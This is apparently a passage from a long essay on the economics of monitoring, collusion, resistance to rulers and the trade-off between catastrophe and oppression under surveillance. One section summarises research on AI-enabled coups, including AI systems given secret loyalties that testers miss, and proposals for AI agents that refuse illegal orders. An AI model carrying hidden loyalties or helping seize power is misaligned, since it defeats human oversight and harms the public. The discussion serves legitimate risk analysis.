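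In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) takes up Juvenal's question. He points out that an equilibrium doesn't enforce itself, because the usual models include only legal moves. In these models, the kiln inspector either visits or stays away. A real inspector can also sell a clean report, and once the game includes that option, honest visits may no longer be her best strategy. Hurwicz calls the game that includes illegal moves the "true game". Enforcement succeeds only if players in that game do better by following the rules than by breaking them.

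Hurwicz thought a finite number of guards could keep the controllers honest. If inspectors take bribes and their elected supervisors ignore it, voters can remove the supervisors, which gives the next ones a selfish reason to keep the inspectors honest. Officials' ambition can also help check corruption without an election. Hurwicz describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors. Higher judicial officials, many of whom wanted better posts, set up a sting that led to arrests and advanced their careers. He also believed that some people are honest whatever the incentives, and he called those with enough power or standing to make others behave "intervenors".

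Guards can also watch each other in a ring. Guard 1 watches a treasure and guard 3, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. Every guard is then watched by another, and the ring works if being watched keeps each guard honest.

A system of three guards fails if all three agree to share the treasure. If the treasure is worth 90 and they split it equally, an outsider can break the conspiracy by offering immunity and a little over 30 to the first guard who confesses. With nine guards, just over 10 is enough. American antitrust officials similarly grant immunity to the first firm that exposes a cartel. But if the treasure is control of the state, the offer is worthless, because no outsider could pay after a successful takeover.

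Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, doubts that the ring would withstand collusion, since each guard has some indirect control over his own monitor. He also proves that an endless chain would fail if the guards had no scruples and neighbours could strike deals. A monitor who catches the previous monitor in misconduct can report it for a reward or hide it for a bribe. If a report would lead to a fine of 10, the guilty monitor will pay up to 10 for silence, so the reward must be at least 10. A reward that large tempts monitors to accuse without investigating. Only the risk of an even larger fine from the next monitor prevents this, and that fine requires a larger reward.

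Suppose that a fifth of monitors at each step investigate honestly and half of their investigations succeed. By Strulovici's inequality, each reward must then be at least 11 per cent larger than the last, so the reward 50 steps along the chain is nearly 200 times the first. No society can pay rewards that grow forever, so honest monitoring breaks down at every step, back to the first monitor. But the proof assumes that every monitor can be bribed. Someone who reports misconduct whatever the bribe can end the chain, so Strulovici concludes that institutions depend on ethical behaviour. His result is a reason to take Hurwicz's intervenors seriously and to worry about how a regime selects its senior staff.

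### Planting violations to test the monitor

A monitor may be lazy even if nobody bribes him. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, considers a restaurant owner, Ann, who pays Bob to compare the till with the bills every night. If she pays him extra for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting none, he will give that report without looking. A flat wage gives him no reason to look either. Rahman's solution is for Ann to secretly take money from the till on some nights. She pays Bob for reporting a mismatch on those nights and for reporting none on the others, so he can't tell which report will earn his wage unless he counts the money.

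A kiln agency could do this by hiding harmless dummies of rebuilt kilns in 10 per cent of workshops, with the owners' help. Suppose a visit takes effort that the inspector counts as a loss of 1, and the agency pays her 11 for finding a dummy and 1.20 for correctly reporting a clean workshop.

| What the inspector does | Average gain per workshop |
|---|---|
| Visits and reports honestly | 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1.20 − 1 = 1.18 |
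| Stays at home and always reports a violation | 0.1 × 11 = 1.10 |
| Stays at home and always reports a clean workshop | 0.9 × 1.20 = 1.08 |

An inspector earns the most by working honestly, but only by a small margin. If the agency used dummies in only 1 per cent of workshops, the reward for finding one would have to exceed 100. The agency should also pay the inspector 11 for reporting a real violation that it later confirms. Otherwise an inspector who could tell a real weapon from a dummy would earn more by calling the workshop clean.

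Several agencies use tests like this. Rahman mentions airport screeners who see images of bombs superimposed on their X-ray screens, and police departments that drop wallets of marked money near patrol officers. Such tests show whether a monitor is paying attention, but they are less useful for showing whether she would resist a large bribe.

Collusion defeats the contract in two ways. If owners tell the inspector where the dummies are, she can earn 2.18 per workshop without inspecting, so she would pay up to 1 per workshop for the information. Rahman points out that keeping quiet is still an equilibrium, but he calls his contracts' vulnerability to collusion a notable weakness. A real violator can also bribe the inspector to file a clean report. She gives up 11 and gets 1.20, so any bribe above 9.80 is enough, and someone building a weapon may be willing to pay far more.

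Bribing an inspector is harder if the violator doesn't know the smallest bribe she would accept. *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) models an agency that pays inspectors different amounts and keeps the amounts secret from the people they inspect. For example, a violation might be worth 10 to an owner and a report of it might cost him 20, while the agency detects half of all false reports and withdraws the bonuses of the inspectors who made them. An inspector with a bonus of 20 expects to lose 10 by lying, so the owner would have to give her his whole gain as a bribe. If half of the inspectors, chosen at random, have a bonus of 20 and the rest have none, the owner can offer 10, which any inspector will accept, and gain nothing. If he offers almost nothing, half of them will report him, and he again gains nothing on average. The agency therefore deters him as well as if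 it gave every inspector a bonus of 20, for half the money.

Secret pay saves money only if inspectors cannot prove to owners what they earn. Ortner and Chassang also find that it can backfire when inspectors already differ in how much they dislike taking bribes. The approach is weak against the apocalyptic residual, because a rich attacker who values only success could outbid any bonus a state can afford.

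### Resisting a ruler together

If the head of the agency is the one abusing its powers, no contract he writes will restrain him, so the people under his control have to do it. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) treats this as a coordination problem among citizens.

The numbers here are illustrative. While a ruler respects the limits on his power, he gets 1 and each of two groups, A and B, gets 8. He can take 3 from A, which raises his payoff to 4. Each group that resists loses 1, and resistance succeeds only if both groups resist. If it succeeds, the ruler loses office and gets 0, and A recovers the 3. The table shows the payoffs to A and B, in that order, after the ruler takes the 3 from A.

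| | B resists | B stays passive |
|---|---|---|
| **A resists** | 7, 7 | 4, 8 |
| **A stays passive** | 5, 7 | 5, 8 |

B does better by staying passive whatever A does. A expects no help, so it stays passive too, and the ruler keeps the 3. By robbing one group at a time, he can get away with abuses that would fail if both groups resisted.

B may decide differently if it could be robbed next. If one robbery goes unpunished and the ruler then robs one group every year, chosen by a coin toss, each group loses 1.5 a year on average. B should be willing to accept a loss of 1 now to prevent this, provided that it values each year at least 40 per cent as much as the year before. A ruler who expects both groups to resist leaves them alone, because he gets 1 by doing so and 0 by robbing one of them.

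He can make it harder for the two groups to ally by sharing what he takes. If he gives the other group 1 of the 3 he takes each time, B will help A only if it values each year at least two-thirds as much as the year before. If A is always the victim, B has no selfish reason to help, however patient it is. This is a serious gap for a control regime, because an agency that searches only one unpopular minority can abuse its powers for years without threatening anyone else.

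Patience isn't enough either, because it is still an equilibrium for neither group to resist. A gains by resisting only if it thinks B is at least one-third likely to join in. A can't count on that if it regards a search without a warrant as an abuse but B regards it as a sensible precaution. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, argue that people can punish collectively only if they share a standard for what deserves punishment, and that an institution has to state it clearly. A rule that every search needs a judge's signature works better than a rule against unreasonable searches, because both groups can see when an official breaks it. Secrecy undermines even a clear rule, because B can't react to a search it doesn't know about.

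Talking helps people to resist together, at least in the laboratory. In *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer* (Cason and Mui, 2015), a leader decided whether to take money from a victim and share it with a beneficiary. Successful joint resistance rose from 15 to 58 per cent when participants could communicate more freely. Communication could also help deter the leader in another experiment by Cason and Mui, where small groups made every decision. Participants risked a few dollars rather than prison, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often people would resist a real dictatorship. The direction of the effect still matters, because a regime that monitors everyone's conversations can make people afraid to talk.

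### A force strong enough to protect

Resistance also depends on what the armed forces do. Timothy Besley and James Robinson (2010) examined why a government that creates an army for protection may lose power to it. To prevent this, the government can pay soldiers enough to make loyalty worthwhile or keep the army too weak to seize power.

Suppose power is worth 100 to the soldiers and they get nothing if a coup fails. A weak army with a 30 per cent chance of success stays loyal if it expects future pay worth more than 30. If the government strengthens the army until a coup would succeed 60 per cent of the time, the pay has to be worth more than 60. The soldiers must also believe that the pay will continue. If they think there is an even chance that a later government will disband them without compensation, the promised pay has to be worth more than 120, which exceeds the value of power itself.

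Such a promise is hard to make believable in a regime against catastrophe, because years of success give each new parliament a reason to cut the regime's budget. The other solution, keeping the force deliberately weak, is unavailable if the force must stop 99.6 per cent of attempts. The comparison with an army is imperfect, because inspectors and analysts don't command tanks. But they hold information on every politician, which they might use to get their way without a coup.

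A ruler has a similar problem with his own supporters. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, starts from the fact that a leader needs supporters to take and keep power. They fight for him because he promises rewards, but once he has won he can cheat them one at a time. He therefore gains by accepting a council or court through which they could jointly bring him down, because this makes his promises believable. Limits on power can therefore begin because a ruler wants them. However, they last only as long as he needs supporters, and they protect those supporters rather than everyone else.

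Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson model the long-run contest between a state and its society, each of which can invest in its own strength. If society begins far ahead, the state stays *weak* and can't enforce much. If the state begins far ahead, society stops investing and the state becomes *despotic*. If they begin closely matched, each keeps investing to avoid falling behind, and the state becomes *inclusive* and ends up with more capacity than a despotic one.

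Suppose that the state and society are fighting over something worth 100. As long as the gap in strength between them is less than 10 units, each extra unit raises a side's chance of winning by 5 percentage points, so it is worth 5. Beyond that gap, the stronger side always wins and extra strength changes nothing. If a unit costs 3, both sides invest when the state has a strength of 30 and society 25. If the state then gets a surveillance system that adds 10 units to its strength, the gap grows to 15. Society stops investing because it can't win, and the state can then stop too without risking a loss.

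The theory suggests that in a control regime, strong oversight and strong control can grow together. A state that crushes its critics may become worse at finding kilns, because nobody exposes its mistakes. However, the theory concerns how institutions develop over generations, and a technology that spreads in ten years may require the state to gain power too quickly for society to keep up.

### What surveillance does to these checks

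In the coordination game, a group that resisted alone lost only 1. If surveillance lets the ruler find and imprison the organisers, that loss might rise to 6. A then needs to be 75 per cent sure of B's support before acting, up from 33 per cent. Caplan noted of the Soviet Union after Stalin that a ruler doesn't have to arrest many people to keep everyone afraid.

Surveillance also exposes people inside the regime who report abuses. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, study a principal who relies on a monitor's reports when the accused can retaliate. If an oversight body opens an inquiry only after a complaint, a corrupt official under investigation can infer that someone has complained. The body can make its inquiries less revealing by also opening some at random. If staff complain about 5 per cent of offices, and the body investigates all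 of those and a random 20 per cent of the rest, only about one inquiry in five follows a complaint. This protection fails if the official can read his staff's messages.

The need for helpers has been another check on rulers. In August 1991, Soviet commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the attempted coup collapsed. If a takeover needs the active help of 100 officials and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all of them comply is 0.6 per cent. If machines replace 90 of them, that chance rises to 60 per cent. Real officials watch their colleagues, so they tend to comply or refuse together. But a ruler who needs fewer people can choose them more carefully.

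In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine the extreme case. They argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power without the soldiers and civil servants whom every past coup has needed. They identify three dangers. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal to them personally. Somebody could give the systems secret loyalties that testers miss and later systems inherit. A few people could also have sole access to capabilities such as planning, hacking and weapons design that outmatch everyone else's. Their proposed remedies include building systems that refuse to help with a coup, auditing them for hidden loyalties, and sharing access among several institutions that can check one another.

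The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) propose something close to the first remedy, AI agents that refuse illegal orders as an honest official would. This could restore the check that automation removes. But whereas human officials each decide for themselves, copies of one AI system are likely to obey or refuse together, so one hidden flaw would disable the whole check. Refusing illegal orders also achieves little against a leader who has first changed the law.

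MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, likewise count takeover by whoever controls superintelligence among the major dangers. To make it harder for one group to dominate, they recommend spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping the best AI available to many parties. But wider access would raise *E*, the number of capable actors in Sotos's formula, if the same systems could help people build catastrophic weapons. Sharing access among a few mutually suspicious institutions, as Davidson and colleagues suggest, avoids most of this conflict between dispersing power and limiting *E*, though those institutions might still collude. The concern about AI-enabled coups rests on reasoning about how they could happen, and there are no past cases from which to estimate a probability.

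### Designs that limit abuse

**Divided authority.** Hurwicz's ring supports dividing powers so that no one can act alone. Suppose an intrusive search needs approval from three bodies, each of which independently approves 20 per cent of abusive requests and 95 per cent of justified ones. Only 0.8 per cent of abusive searches go ahead, but 14 per cent of justified ones are blocked. If a regime must stop 99.6 per cent of attempts at catastrophic misuse, each body would have to approve about 99.9 per cent of justified requests within the response window.

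Alternatively, police could act at once in an emergency, and the other bodies would have to review the search within days. This keeps control effective but allows some abuses before anyone objects. Officials could also call every search an emergency. Either version fails if one party appoints all three bodies, because their approvals are then no longer independent.

**Two-way transparency.** In *The Transparent Society* (1998), the writer David Brin proposed that if officials can watch citizens, citizens should be able to watch officials. Hurwicz's voters and Weingast's groups need that view of officials, because they can't punish abuses they don't see. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann think that such a system could limit abuse but would destroy privacy.

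Equal access to information also doesn't create equal power. A citizen who sees an official break the law needs a court or an election to act on it, whereas the official may have armed police. In a crisis, mutual watching could help the ruler more than the public, by showing him who is organising against him. If the public can see where inspectors are going, so can an attacker, who then knows which workshops won't be inspected. Publishing inspection records some months later would keep visits unpredictable and still let voters judge the agency, provided the agency can't edit the records first.

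**Revealing only a specified fact.** Andrew Trask, Emma Bluemke and colleagues (2020) use the term *structured transparency* for systems that let people learn and verify an agreed fact without seeing the underlying data. The sensor at the Soviet missile factory worked roughly like this. Coe and Vaynman's model strongly supports such inspections between states, because they expose no other secrets. Within a state, officials who see only that a workshop holds a rebuilt kiln learn nothing they could use against the owner politically.

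Peterson and colleagues favour a decentralised network that shows data to humans only when it meets criteria everyone agreed on beforehand. They cite an early attempt called ThinThread, a programme started by William Binney, a senior official at the American National Security Agency. It kept data on individuals encrypted unless a judge found probable cause to link the target to serious crime. The agency cancelled it shortly before the attacks of September 2001 and eventually adopted a similar system without those protections.

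ThinThread shows one way the design can fail. Its data collection was useful with or without the encryption, so a few officials could decide to remove that safeguard. Whoever controls the software could likewise change what triggers an alarm from a rebuilt kiln to an opposition meeting. Peterson and colleagues therefore propose publishing the design and having all parties adopt it at the same time, but they add that it needs far more secure software than most computers now run. False alarms are a separate problem, since each one opens an innocent person's records even when the system works as agreed.

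**Expiry dates.** A law can make the regime's powers lapse after, say, three years unless parliament renews them. Weingast's game explains why this might help. Normally, people who object to an abuse have to organise against it, while the ruler only has to wait. With an expiry date, the ruler has to assemble a majority to keep his powers, and his opponents only have to withhold their votes. Every group can also recognise the date as a limit, so they have a clear signal to resist if he keeps using the powers after it.

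This works only while the ruler still needs parliament. If the agency has enough information on members of parliament to intimidate them, renewal becomes a formality. Frequent votes can also become routine when nothing has gone wrong, and each one is a chance to add a little more power. Letting the regime lapse is also dangerous. With Sotos's inputs, one month without any control carries a 1.5 per cent chance of catastrophe, about as much as 20 years under a regime that stops 99.6 per cent of attempts. It would be safer for the strongest powers, such as searches without a warrant, to expire separately while licensing and basic inspections continue. Members could then vote against a power they distrust without shutting down the whole regime.

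## How much control: weighing extinction against oppression

Divided authority, expiry dates and similar safeguards make abuse less likely but don't rule it out, so a society that fears both extinction and oppression has to decide how much control to accept. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) distinguishes "bottom-up" misuse by citizens from "top-down" misuse by rulers, and warns that intense surveillance to prevent misuse by citizens could easily become an overcorrection that leads to misuse by rulers.

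### A model with two irreversible outcomes

Suppose, for illustration, that extinction has a hazard rate of 1 per cent a year without any control, and that oppression has a hazard rate of 0.5 per cent a year under full control. For control effectiveness *c* in between, let

extinction hazard = 0.01(1 − *c*)²

oppression hazard = 0.005*c*²

The first formula fits a catastrophe that requires two separate acts, each of which the regime stops with probability *c*. Under the second, a state's first powers add little danger and its last powers add the most. Both outcomes are permanent, so only the one that happens first matters.

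| *c* | Extinction hazard per year | Oppression hazard per year | Median time until either happens | Chance that extinction comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0 | 69 years | 100% |
| 1/3 | 0.44% | 0.06% | 139 years | 89% |
| 2/3 | 0.11% | 0.22% | 208 years | 33% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5% | 139 years | 0 |

The median is longest when a small increase in control raises one hazard by as much as it lowers the other. That is the case at *c* = 2/3, where 0.02(1 − *c*) = 0.01*c*.

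If the two coefficients are *a* and *b* instead of 0.01 and 0.005, the best level is *a*/(*a* + *b*). The median at that level is the sum of the medians under no control and full control, which here is 69 + 139 = 208 years. No choice of *c* can therefore give this society a median of 1,000 years. To reach that, it would have to lower *a* and *b* to about a fifth of their present values.

The advice to stop at two-thirds control depends on the shape of the hazard curves. If a single act can end civilisation, as in Sotos's model, the extinction hazard is 0.01(1 − *c*). The total hazard then falls all the way to *c* = 1, so full control is best, with a median of 139 years.

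### If oppression is less bad, or ends

So far the model treats the two outcomes as equally bad. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* says that a perpetual dystopia could be as bad as extinction, or worse. Others may think it less bad, because people would still be alive. Someone who thinks oppression is half as bad as extinction should halve its hazard before adding it to the extinction hazard, which raises the best level of control to 80 per cent. Extinction then comes first only 11 per cent of the time, but the median falls to 193 years. Someone who thinks oppression is twice as bad as extinction would choose 50 per cent.

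Weighting the yearly hazards in this way makes sense for the next few decades. But if the hazards stay constant, one of the two outcomes is certain to happen eventually. Someone who cares as much about the distant future as about the present, and finds oppression even slightly better than extinction, would then choose full control to ensure that oppression comes first. This argument for full control no longer holds if later generations can reduce both hazards.

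Oppression might also end. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted by 80,000 Hours, counts a dystopia as an existential catastrophe if it destroys almost all of humanity's potential, even if it doesn't last forever. He calls it a dark age if it ends with humanity's chances intact. If half of all takeovers are dark ages, the hazard of irreversible oppression halves, the best *c* rises to 80 per cent, and the median number of free years before an irreversible outcome rises to 347.

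If every takeover eventually ended, after 50 years on average, and the rulers prevented extinction in the meantime, full control would be best. Society would never die out, and it would be free for 200 years at a time on average, or 80 per cent of the time. But the surveillance that prevents extinction also makes rulers harder to remove, so takeovers are least likely to end under the full control this argument recommends.

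### Repression that creates attackers

Control may also change how many people want to destroy civilisation. Milan Ćirković (2024), in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that the membership of this group, the "apocalyptic residual", can change, and proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of its members. His example is Ye Wenjie in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, and years later she invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which surveillance gradually leads to totalitarianism, which radicalises more people and makes the world more vulnerable.

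To test the argument, multiply the extinction hazard by (1 + 3*c*), so that full control quadruples the threat it has to contain. The total hazard becomes

0.01(1 + 3*c*)(1 − *c*)² + 0.005*c*²

A little control is now slightly worse than none. At a *c* of 13 per cent the median is 65 years, compared with 69 without control, and control helps only above 27 per cent. The best level rises from 67 to 87 per cent, and the median at the best level falls from 208 years to 158.

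Radicalisation therefore makes control less valuable and partial control dangerous, and a state that builds up its powers gradually has to pass through the harmful range. Even so, in the model radicalisation should lead a society to want more control, because a regime near full control stops almost everyone it has radicalised. This conclusion fails if the state can't get near full control. A state that could never stop more than a quarter of attempts would do better to impose no control, and if the multiplier were (1 + 10*c*), a state would need to stop at least 69 per cent of attempts before control did any good.

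Nobody knows how large the multiplier is. Ćirković offers no data and relies on a novel and on scholars of totalitarianism such as Hannah Arendt. Even in the novel, Ye's main collaborator is an American billionaire won over by a radical ecological ideology. Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would cut Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Quadrupling the residual might then raise the risk by 10 or 20 per cent, which also suggests a small effect. With a multiplier of (1 + 0.2*c*), the best level is 69 per cent and the median is 200 years, almost the same as without radicalisation.

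The model better supports Ćirković's recommendation to limit totalitarianism and deradicalise people it has already affected. If a less repressive regime reduced the multiplier from (1 + 3*c*) to (1 + *c*), the median would rise from 158 to 178 years and the best level of control would fall to 77 per cent. Ćirković presents his recommendation as an addition to Bostrom's proposals and concedes that something like the High-tech Panopticon could be necessary in an unlucky world.

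### The case for building the capacity early

Bostrom calls his argument a *pro tanto* reason for stronger policing and global governance, meaning a reason in their favour that others may outweigh. He does not judge whether they do. His argument also supports only the capacity to suppress acts that a very large majority condemns and to resolve interstate disputes that could devastate civilisation.

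Bostrom points out that a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build, while a newly published discovery might give only days or hours of warning. A society could therefore build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off, though he accepts that even on standby it might make oppression more likely. For illustration, suppose each year brings a 0.2 per cent chance of a discovery that would end civilisation within days, and the standby system would stop 90 per cent of these disasters. The system would cut the annual extinction hazard by 0.18 percentage points, so it would be worth having if it added less than that to the annual hazard of oppression.

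Bostrom also argues that a careful project begun in calm times could lower the risk of totalitarianism by making a more dangerous one unnecessary. If the careful project has a 10 per cent chance of ending in oppression and a project begun in panic has a 30 per cent chance, building early is safer whenever the probability of a panicked project would otherwise be above one-third. He expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. This makes it plausible that a project begun in panic would be more dangerous, but a frightened government might also later expand the careful project.

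### States as a source of catastrophe

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about technological progress, rejects the capacity even if preventing existential risk is all that matters. In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, he observes that states have caused the events closest to Bostrom's threshold for devastation. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 per cent of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge executed nearly 20 per cent of Cambodia's. Many of the worst killings took place within a state's own borders, where a world government would offer no protection.

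Tabarrok expects a global surveillance state to be dangerous even if it stays loyal to its mission. To prevent disasters for centuries, it would have to keep power that long, so it would have reason to crush dissent and block any invention that might create rivals. It would also want powerful weapons, so it might search for black balls itself. If it lost interest in the mission, it would still have all these powers. He notes that governments already fail at far easier tasks, such as ending farm subsidies that do more harm than good.

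In the two-hazard model, this objection adds a third term, the chance that the controllers cause a catastrophe, here assumed to be proportional to *c*. If this hazard reaches 2 per cent a year at full control, no level of control improves on having none. At 1 per cent, the best level is one-third and the median is 83 years, only 14 more than without control. So Tabarrok's conclusion requires that a state with full control would devastate civilisation about once every 50 years on average. None of the massacres he lists killed as much as 15 per cent of the world's population, but none of the states responsible ruled the whole world or could watch everyone in it, so the historical record can't rule out a rate that high.

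Some readers who replied to the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Bostrom analyses the panopticon more than he recommends it. Tabarrok answered that the paper's policy summary says civilisation "would need" worldwide real-time surveillance to have a general defence against easy mass destruction. Both sides are right about the text, since the summary states what such a defence requires but leaves open whether it justifies the surveillance.

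Another reader suggested that unusually strong controls might be needed only during a dangerous period and could be relaxed afterwards. In the model, 50 years at a *c* of two-thirds carry about a 15 per cent chance of an irreversible outcome, compared with 39 per cent without control, so temporary control would be valuable if it ended. Tabarrok replied that nobody has shown how to make a government with such powers step down.

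Even without a world state, some of the problem of power remains. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that preventing the killing of everyone requires somebody to have the power to prevent it, whether or not that power is centralised.

### Lowering both hazards

The best median is the sum of the two extreme ones, so a society can gain more by changing *a* and *b* than by adjusting *c*.

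| Change to the original model | Best *c* | Median at that level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 208 years |
| Extinction hazard halved | 50% | 277 years |
| Oppression hazard halved | 80% | 347 years |
| Both halved | 67% | 416 years |

Halving the extinction hazard also reduces the actual hazard of oppression, from 0.22 to 0.125 per cent a year, because society then needs less control.

**Defensive technology.** Vaccines, masks and air filters can make an attack less deadly without anyone having to watch the attacker. Bostrom's principle of *differential technological development* calls for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Tabarrok argues for fast progress on every front, assuming that each dangerous invention has an antidote. If ten inventions, including one weapon and its antidote, arrive one at a time in random order, the weapon comes first half of the time.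 If faster progress delivers them in two batches of five, the weapon comes first only 28 per cent of the time, because the two often arrive together.

A commenter pointed out that an antidote must be deployed as well as invented. An attacker has to succeed only once, while a vaccine may have to reach everyone. If deployment takes five years and the chance of an attack is 10 per cent a year, the chance of disaster is 41 per cent even when the weapon and the antidote are discovered at the same time. Tabarrok answered that he counts something as an antidote only if it is cheap and powerful enough to counter the weapon when both appear together. This definition makes his argument valid, but it also makes it much less certain that every weapon has an antidote. Like Sotos, Barnett and Scher (2025) doubt in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that defence can keep up with attack in biology.

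Ćirković thinks Bostrom too readily assumes that invention is random. He wants researchers to map possible technologies and how they depend on one another, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, so that society can identify catastrophic technologies, Bostrom's "black balls", and avoid inventing them. Researchers could combine expert surveys, patent analysis and simulations, as engineers have done on a small scale in aerospace. He compares the knowledge needed to that of a good car mechanic, who doesn't know every part of a car but has a clear idea of which groups of parts do what and which are likely to fail.

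The comparison with mechanics makes the task look easier than it is, since mechanics learn from cars that have already broken down. Ćirković admits that the task is very complex and answers with examples of experts who wrongly called something impossible, such as Auguste Comte, who said we could never learn the chemistry of stars. These examples show that pessimists can be wrong, but not that the map is feasible. Errors in the map would also do harm. Suppose 10 of 10,000 lines of research lead to black balls, and the map identifies 90 per cent of these but wrongly marks 5 per cent of the rest. Society would then have to restrict about 500 harmless lines to stop nine dangerous ones, and some of the 500 might have led to antidotes.

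An accurate map of dangerous technologies would also help the residual, the few people willing to use them for mass destruction. In Bostrom's story of the easy atomic bomb, the physicist Leo Szilard can't persuade colleagues to stop publishing without explaining the danger, which spreads the knowledge he wants to contain. Whoever draws the map would have to keep the most dangerous parts secret, so the public could hardly check whether a ban was justified.

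A state can often control dangerous materials by watching a few suppliers instead of the whole population. Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories need not own synthesis machines. A list of DNA orders is much less useful to a dictator than recordings from a microphone worn by every citizen. If control of materials stops 60 per cent of dangerous acts and its oppression hazard is a tenth of that in the original formula, the median is about 390 years, nearly twice the best that general surveillance achieves. But if the ingredients are as common as glass and batteries, such control might stop only 10 per cent of dangerous acts, and the median would be 86 years.

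Restrictions also lose value if attackers soon get the technology elsewhere. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models this for AI systems that a developer could either release for anyone to download or keep under controlled access. If adversaries obtain a withheld capability at a rate λ per year and the discount rate is ρ, they have it for a share λ/(λ + ρ) of the discounted future. With ρ at 5 per cent, that share is half if they take 20 years on average to obtain it, and 95 per cent if they take one. Faster adversaries always strengthen the case for release, because withholding then mostly delays defenders. But control can still be better, however fast adversaries are, if opportunistic misuse is severe or if it matters enough that a release can't be undone.

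### What published estimates can settle

A search found no published model that estimates the trade-off between extinction and oppression with calibrated numbers. The closest framework, from economics, is *The New Comparative Economics* (Djankov, Glaeser and colleagues, 2003), which treats the choice of institutions as a trade-off between the harms of disorder and those of dictatorship. The two-hazard model has the same structure, but economists can compare many countries that have chosen different institutions, and no similar data exist on civilisations that have gone extinct.

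Barnett and Scher use their own judgement to rate four responses to advanced AI. They give a light-touch approach a high risk of misuse and a medium risk of harmful lock-in, such as a stable authoritarian world regime. They give an American national project a low risk of misuse and a high risk of lock-in, which fits the trade-off between the two risks. But they rate an internationally coordinated halt low on misuse and medium on lock-in, so in their view it carries less risk of misuse than the light-touch approach and no more risk of lock-in. These ratings are opinions from an institute that favours a halt, and they don't include probabilities.

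Estimates exist for both hazards, but those for extinction differ too much to settle the choice of *c*. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses forecasts to derive the yearly chance that a biological catastrophe causes extinction during a future dangerous period. The chance is 0.02286 per cent based on forecasts by experts in the field, and 0.00016 per cent based on those by superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Caplan's estimate for lasting totalitarianism comes to about 0.005 per cent a year. With these figures as *a* and *b*, the best level of control is 82 per cent using the experts' number and 3 per cent using the superforecasters'.

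Even that range is too narrow. The forecasters presumably allowed for the controls they expected, whereas *a* is the hazard with no control and *b* the hazard with full control. If *b* is instead based on Caplan's 25 per cent for a world with a single government, the experts' number gives 44 per cent. 80,000 Hours is unsure whether the added safety from surveillance is worth the risk to political freedom. It suggests developing forms of surveillance more compatible with privacy and public oversight, which would lower *b* and so help at any of these levels of control.

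## Whether a control regime lasts

In the two-hazard model, a society chooses the effectiveness of its controls once and then keeps it. Real regimes can lose it. A wave of violations can overwhelm the police, politicians can amend the law to remove limits on the regime's powers, and new technology can make old controls useless. A regime that survives all of this may be so durable that nobody can correct its mistakes.

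### When violations overwhelm enforcement

Punishment requires officers, courts and prison cells, so a state can punish only a limited number of people at once. *The dynamics of deterrence* (Kleiman and Kilmer, 2009) shows that, with this limit, the same people under the same law can settle into either a low or a high rate of violation.

Suppose each of 100 kiln owners could gain 1 by breaking a rule. The police know who the violators are but can punish only ten, and the penalty is 5. If *v* owners break the rule and the police choose ten of them at random, each violator expects to lose 5 × 10/*v*, or 50/*v*. Violating is worthwhile if this expected loss is less than 1.

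| Violators | Chance of punishment | Expected penalty | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5.00 | They stop |
| 40 | 25% | 1.25 | They stop |
| 60 | 17% | 0.83 | They continue and others join them |
| 100 | 10% | 0.50 | They continue |

Full compliance is an equilibrium, since a lone violator is certain to be punished. Universal violation is also an equilibrium, since an owner who stopped violating would give up a gain of 1 to avoid an expected penalty of 0.5. The tipping point between them is 50 violators, so the regime recovers from a shock that turns 40 owners into violators but collapses after one that turns 60.

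The police also punish more people under the collapsed regime, ten in every round compared with none under full compliance. The collapsed regime protects poorly against a catastrophe, because an owner building a weapon faces the same 10 per cent risk of punishment as the 99 others who are only cutting corners.

In this model the tipping point equals the number of people the police can punish, multiplied by the penalty and divided by the gain. Police who could punish only one person would still deter a lone violator, so after some quiet years most of the force looks idle. If parliament cuts it to that size, compliance continues, but the tipping point falls from 50 violators to 5. The tipping point also halves if misusing kilns becomes twice as profitable.

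Independent lapses are unlikely to cause a collapse. If each owner broke the rule by mistake 10 per cent of the time, the chance that 50 did so at once would be practically zero. A collapse requires something that affects many owners together, such as a rumour that the police are on strike. Kleiman (2005), in *When Brute Force Fails*, concedes that the good equilibrium is vulnerable to coordinated violation, but he thinks offenders rarely coordinate explicitly. That is more reassuring about illegal parking, his main example, than about an attacker who could keep the police busy by paying other people to break minor rules on the day he acts.

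Bond and Hagerty (2009), in *Preventing crime waves*, likewise find that multiple equilibria arise naturally when a government fixes its enforcement resources in advance and can't increase them quickly. They conclude that this is a reason, besides Stigler's, not to give moderate offences the maximum penalty.

### Getting back to compliance

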